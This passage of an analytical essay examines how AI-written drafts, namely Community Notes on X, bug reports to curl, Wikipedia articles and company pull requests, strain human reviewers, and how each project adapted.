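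Poynter's AI writer takes the opposite approach and covers only US politics. Poynter predicts on its page that the bot will probably have a low helpfulness rating. A journalism institute running an experiment can accept a low rating more easily than a developer who wants many notes displayed. The bot was also still writing trial notes, so the quota had not yet constrained it.

DiResta's bot also has trouble accessing sources. Many state and local government websites block automated access, and election officials often post explanations on social networks that the bot cannot read. It then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information, while a human writer could link to the official statement immediately.

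### A filter after too many weak notes

Nathan Young and his lead developer built the bot that wrote the first AI note X displayed. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young (2025) reports that people saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks and admits that it had been producing "far too many mediocre/bad notes".

The bot uses Perplexity, an AI search service, to research a post, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write the note. It then opens the cited page and checks that the text supports the note, because language models often invent links. After the weak notes, Young added stricter filters that check whether the original post was rhetorical or sarcastic, whether the note makes a significant correction, and whether it describes something that happened rather than something that didn't.

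The last question is about the bot's habit of declaring that an event had not happened after seeing only a few search results. Young's instructions to the model include an example about rumours that Donald Trump had died, in which the bad note calls the rumours false, while the good one says that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August 2025 and links to a report. A rater can confirm the good note by opening one link, so this filter probably saves raters' time on the notes that pass as well as on those it removes.

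Young had his own reason to filter notes, because X limited how often the bot could post until it had written more good ones. Before that, raters had carried much of the burden of its weak notes.

A wrong note can reach the public even if raters never approve it. In October 2025, an AI account proposed a note saying that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017, when the video was new. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the note never reached Helpful status, but contributors could see the draft and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. Each additional wrong draft that contributors can see is another that could spread this way.

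### Why contributors stay or leave

Contributors who have spoken publicly talk more about their motives than their workload. Zach Lewis, a 21-year-old software engineer, told CJR in *Get Noted* (2025) that he joined after friends fell for misinformation during the pandemic and began taking hydroxychloroquine. A former contributor from Norway still liked the idea of Community Notes but had left X because he disapproved of how it had changed.

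An early member of the programme writes in *What do I think about Twitter/X Community Notes*, a post on the forum Tildes, that the low success rate "makes burnout very real", particularly for experts whose accurate notes stay Undecided. The writer had left Twitter but does not say that burnout was the reason.

Among newcomers, having a first note published seems to make little difference to whether they write again. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found no clear effect, although an article about their preprint, Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*, put it at 5%. Even a 5% effect would explain very little of the decline in new authors who write again. The share who did so within four months fell by 13 points, from 67% of those who started in January 2024 to 54% of those who started in February 2025. The share of notes that X displayed fell by about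 five points between March 2024 and May 2025, from 13.1% to 8.2%, so a 5% effect would account for about a quarter of a point.

Burnout could still matter among experienced writers, who have put in far more work. Indicator reports that the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all Helpful notes in 2024, so losing a few of them would hurt the programme. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports X's Keith Coleman as saying that the programme's most active users like AI writers and have asked for features for them. Coleman is an executive describing his own users, and those users don't include people who have left.

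Notes can also lose the Helpful status that raters gave them. CJR found a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's X posts "not helpful". The note had reached Helpful status about three hours after it was proposed and lost it about a day later. CJR found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and one other. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused the reversal, since many notes lose their status without a campaign. But a few organised people could cancel the work of raters who checked a note carefully.

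Isabel Holmes, a researcher at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told CJR that moderation is work and that platforms should pay for it. Paying raters might get more hours of rating, especially for notes that volunteers avoid, but the company would then choose who judges its notes.

None of these contributors says how long rating takes or whether AI drafts have made it harder. The interviews include no one who only rates, although the question is whether those people have enough time.

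### Three queues outside fact-checking

Reviewers elsewhere have faced similar surges of AI-written work. The cases below come from curl (an open-source program for transferring data over the internet), Wikipedia, and a software company that set out to double its programmers' output.

| Queue | Who pays for a bad draft | What happens if no person acts | What reviewers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security reports to curl | Maintainers, who have to disprove it | A real flaw stays in the software | Stopped paying for reports, then opened minor ones to the public |
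| Articles on Wikipedia | Readers who see it and editors who remove it | The text stays public | Made deletion faster and put the burden of checking on whoever wants the text back |
| Code at the company | Reviewers, then users if a fault gets through | Software may be the only reviewer | Relied more on automated review and commented less |

Unlike curl's maintainers and Wikipedia's editors, volunteers on X can ignore a bad draft without harming the public, because unrated notes stay hidden.

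### When curl's reports improved

curl began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws in 2019. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of reports used to be real, but that the share fell below 5% from 2025. Many of the false ones were AI-written. Sending one cost almost nothing and might earn money, while disproving one could take maintainers a long time. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project to* reports that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026.

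Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January. He decided against charging a fee for each report, because handling international payments would add work and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

The false reports then nearly disappeared, but the total number of reports kept rising. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that Stenberg mostly credits better AI tools and points out that projects on other reporting platforms saw the same change. Ending the payments may have helped, but it cannot explain an improvement in projects that did not do the same.

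In April 2026, 15–16% of the reports to curl were real vulnerabilities again, and another 30% were ordinary bugs, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. A report arrived about once a day, compared with once every 50 hours in 2025. At those rates, the number of real vulnerabilities reported to curl would rise from fewer than nine a year to more than fifty.

A real vulnerability report takes much more work than a false one. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg writes that a maintainer has to verify the claim, assess how serious the flaw is, write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. He was spending nearly all his days on this work, and his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

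Better drafts therefore made the overload worse. Community Notes should suffer less from this, because a rater who approves a note has nothing further to do. But a correct note, like a correct report to curl, may still not be worth the reviewer's time. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the facts backwards, so its proposed patch would have created the flaw it described.

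Most of those reports described the code correctly but misjudged its importance, much as an AI note can accurately fact-check a joke that needed no correction. The maintainers had also raised their standard for calling something a minor vulnerability, which probably increased the number of reports they classed as ordinary bugs. A stricter standard reduces the work on advisories, but someone still has to read each report to apply it.

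curl made its biggest change in October, when about ten reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days after it. Since 26 October, it has handled all but the most serious reports in public so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). He also explains that the project cannot just dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because if curl refuses to register a real one in the public catalogue of security flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it.

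curl also adopted a limit that resembles X's quota. No contributor, with or without AI, may have more than two proposed code changes open at once, Stenberg wrote in his weekly update of 24 October 2026. The limit leaves a contributor waiting when maintainers fall behind, because a place opens only when they finish with an earlier change. X's quota lacks this link to reviewers' capacity.

It is unclear how typical curl was. While curl still paid for reports, HackerOne, which hosted its programme, compared it with similar open-source projects. curl's report volume had risen sharply, but volumes at the others, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly, so curl's experience did not generalise at that point. By April, 27 other projects, including Ruby, had told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. The problem had spread, but the replies don't show what share of all projects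 had it, because projects without it had less reason to reply.

### Faster deletion on Wikipedia

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion, which is a long time if a chatbot can write an article in a minute. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* explains that administrators can now delete AI-written pages that meet certain criteria without that wait.

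The criteria cover signs that the author never read the text. One sign is a phrase the chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Another, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, is a citation to a paper that does not exist or is unrelated to the subject, such as research on beetles in an article about computer science.

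An administrator can spot a leftover chatbot phrase in seconds, so under this rule rejecting a careless draft takes almost as little effort as producing one. But anyone can avoid this check by deleting the phrase before submitting, and better models make fewer crude citation mistakes. curl's experience suggests that polished drafts can replace careless ones within months, and editors would then have to check the claims in each draft.

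Another Wikipedia rule, on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, lets editors avoid that work by judging the author. If a user has a history of AI use, editors can revert a series of that user's contributions without reviewing them. Under the same policy, anyone who wants to restore the text must check it first, which may include confirming that the sources are reliable and support the content. This saves reviewers time, but it also removes some good edits, which are lost unless someone restores them.

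X could borrow the idea of making the author do more of the checking, for example by requiring AI writers to submit the exact passage that supports each claim. Raters could then compare the claim with a short passage instead of searching through a page. Young's bot already has to find this passage when it checks its links.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better data than a personal account. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output approached that level ten months later, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

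Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, so people must have left some unreviewed. When people did review, they increasingly approved without a comment. The company measured its success by the number of merged changes, which rose whether or not anyone had read them carefully.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging, which is some evidence that reviewers had not let more faulty code through. They may have had little to say because the code was good, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. But AI authorship rose most steeply after November 2025, so some faults may not have surfaced by April. And because the number of changes doubled, a flat share still means twice as many faulty changes.

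He and his colleagues chose an unusually favourable company, which placed no limits on its developers' use of AI tools, and they regard the effects as an upper bound. But broader studies find similar signs of thinner review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, human reviewers made fewer and fewer comments per thousand lines of code. The decline also affected changes without detectable AI use, so greater trust in AI-written code can't fully explain it. A general shortage of time could explain the decline, but so could longer code that needs fewer comments per line.

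*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source changes written by a person with AI help received no review or comment from anyone else. It also found that contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Careful reviewers would be slower to approve outsiders' changes and would scrutinize them more, because outsiders know the code less well.

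Programmers find out about some missed errors when the software breaks and someone has to reverse a change. A wrong note on X causes no such failure, and it can lose Helpful status only if later raters notice the error that earlier ones missed.
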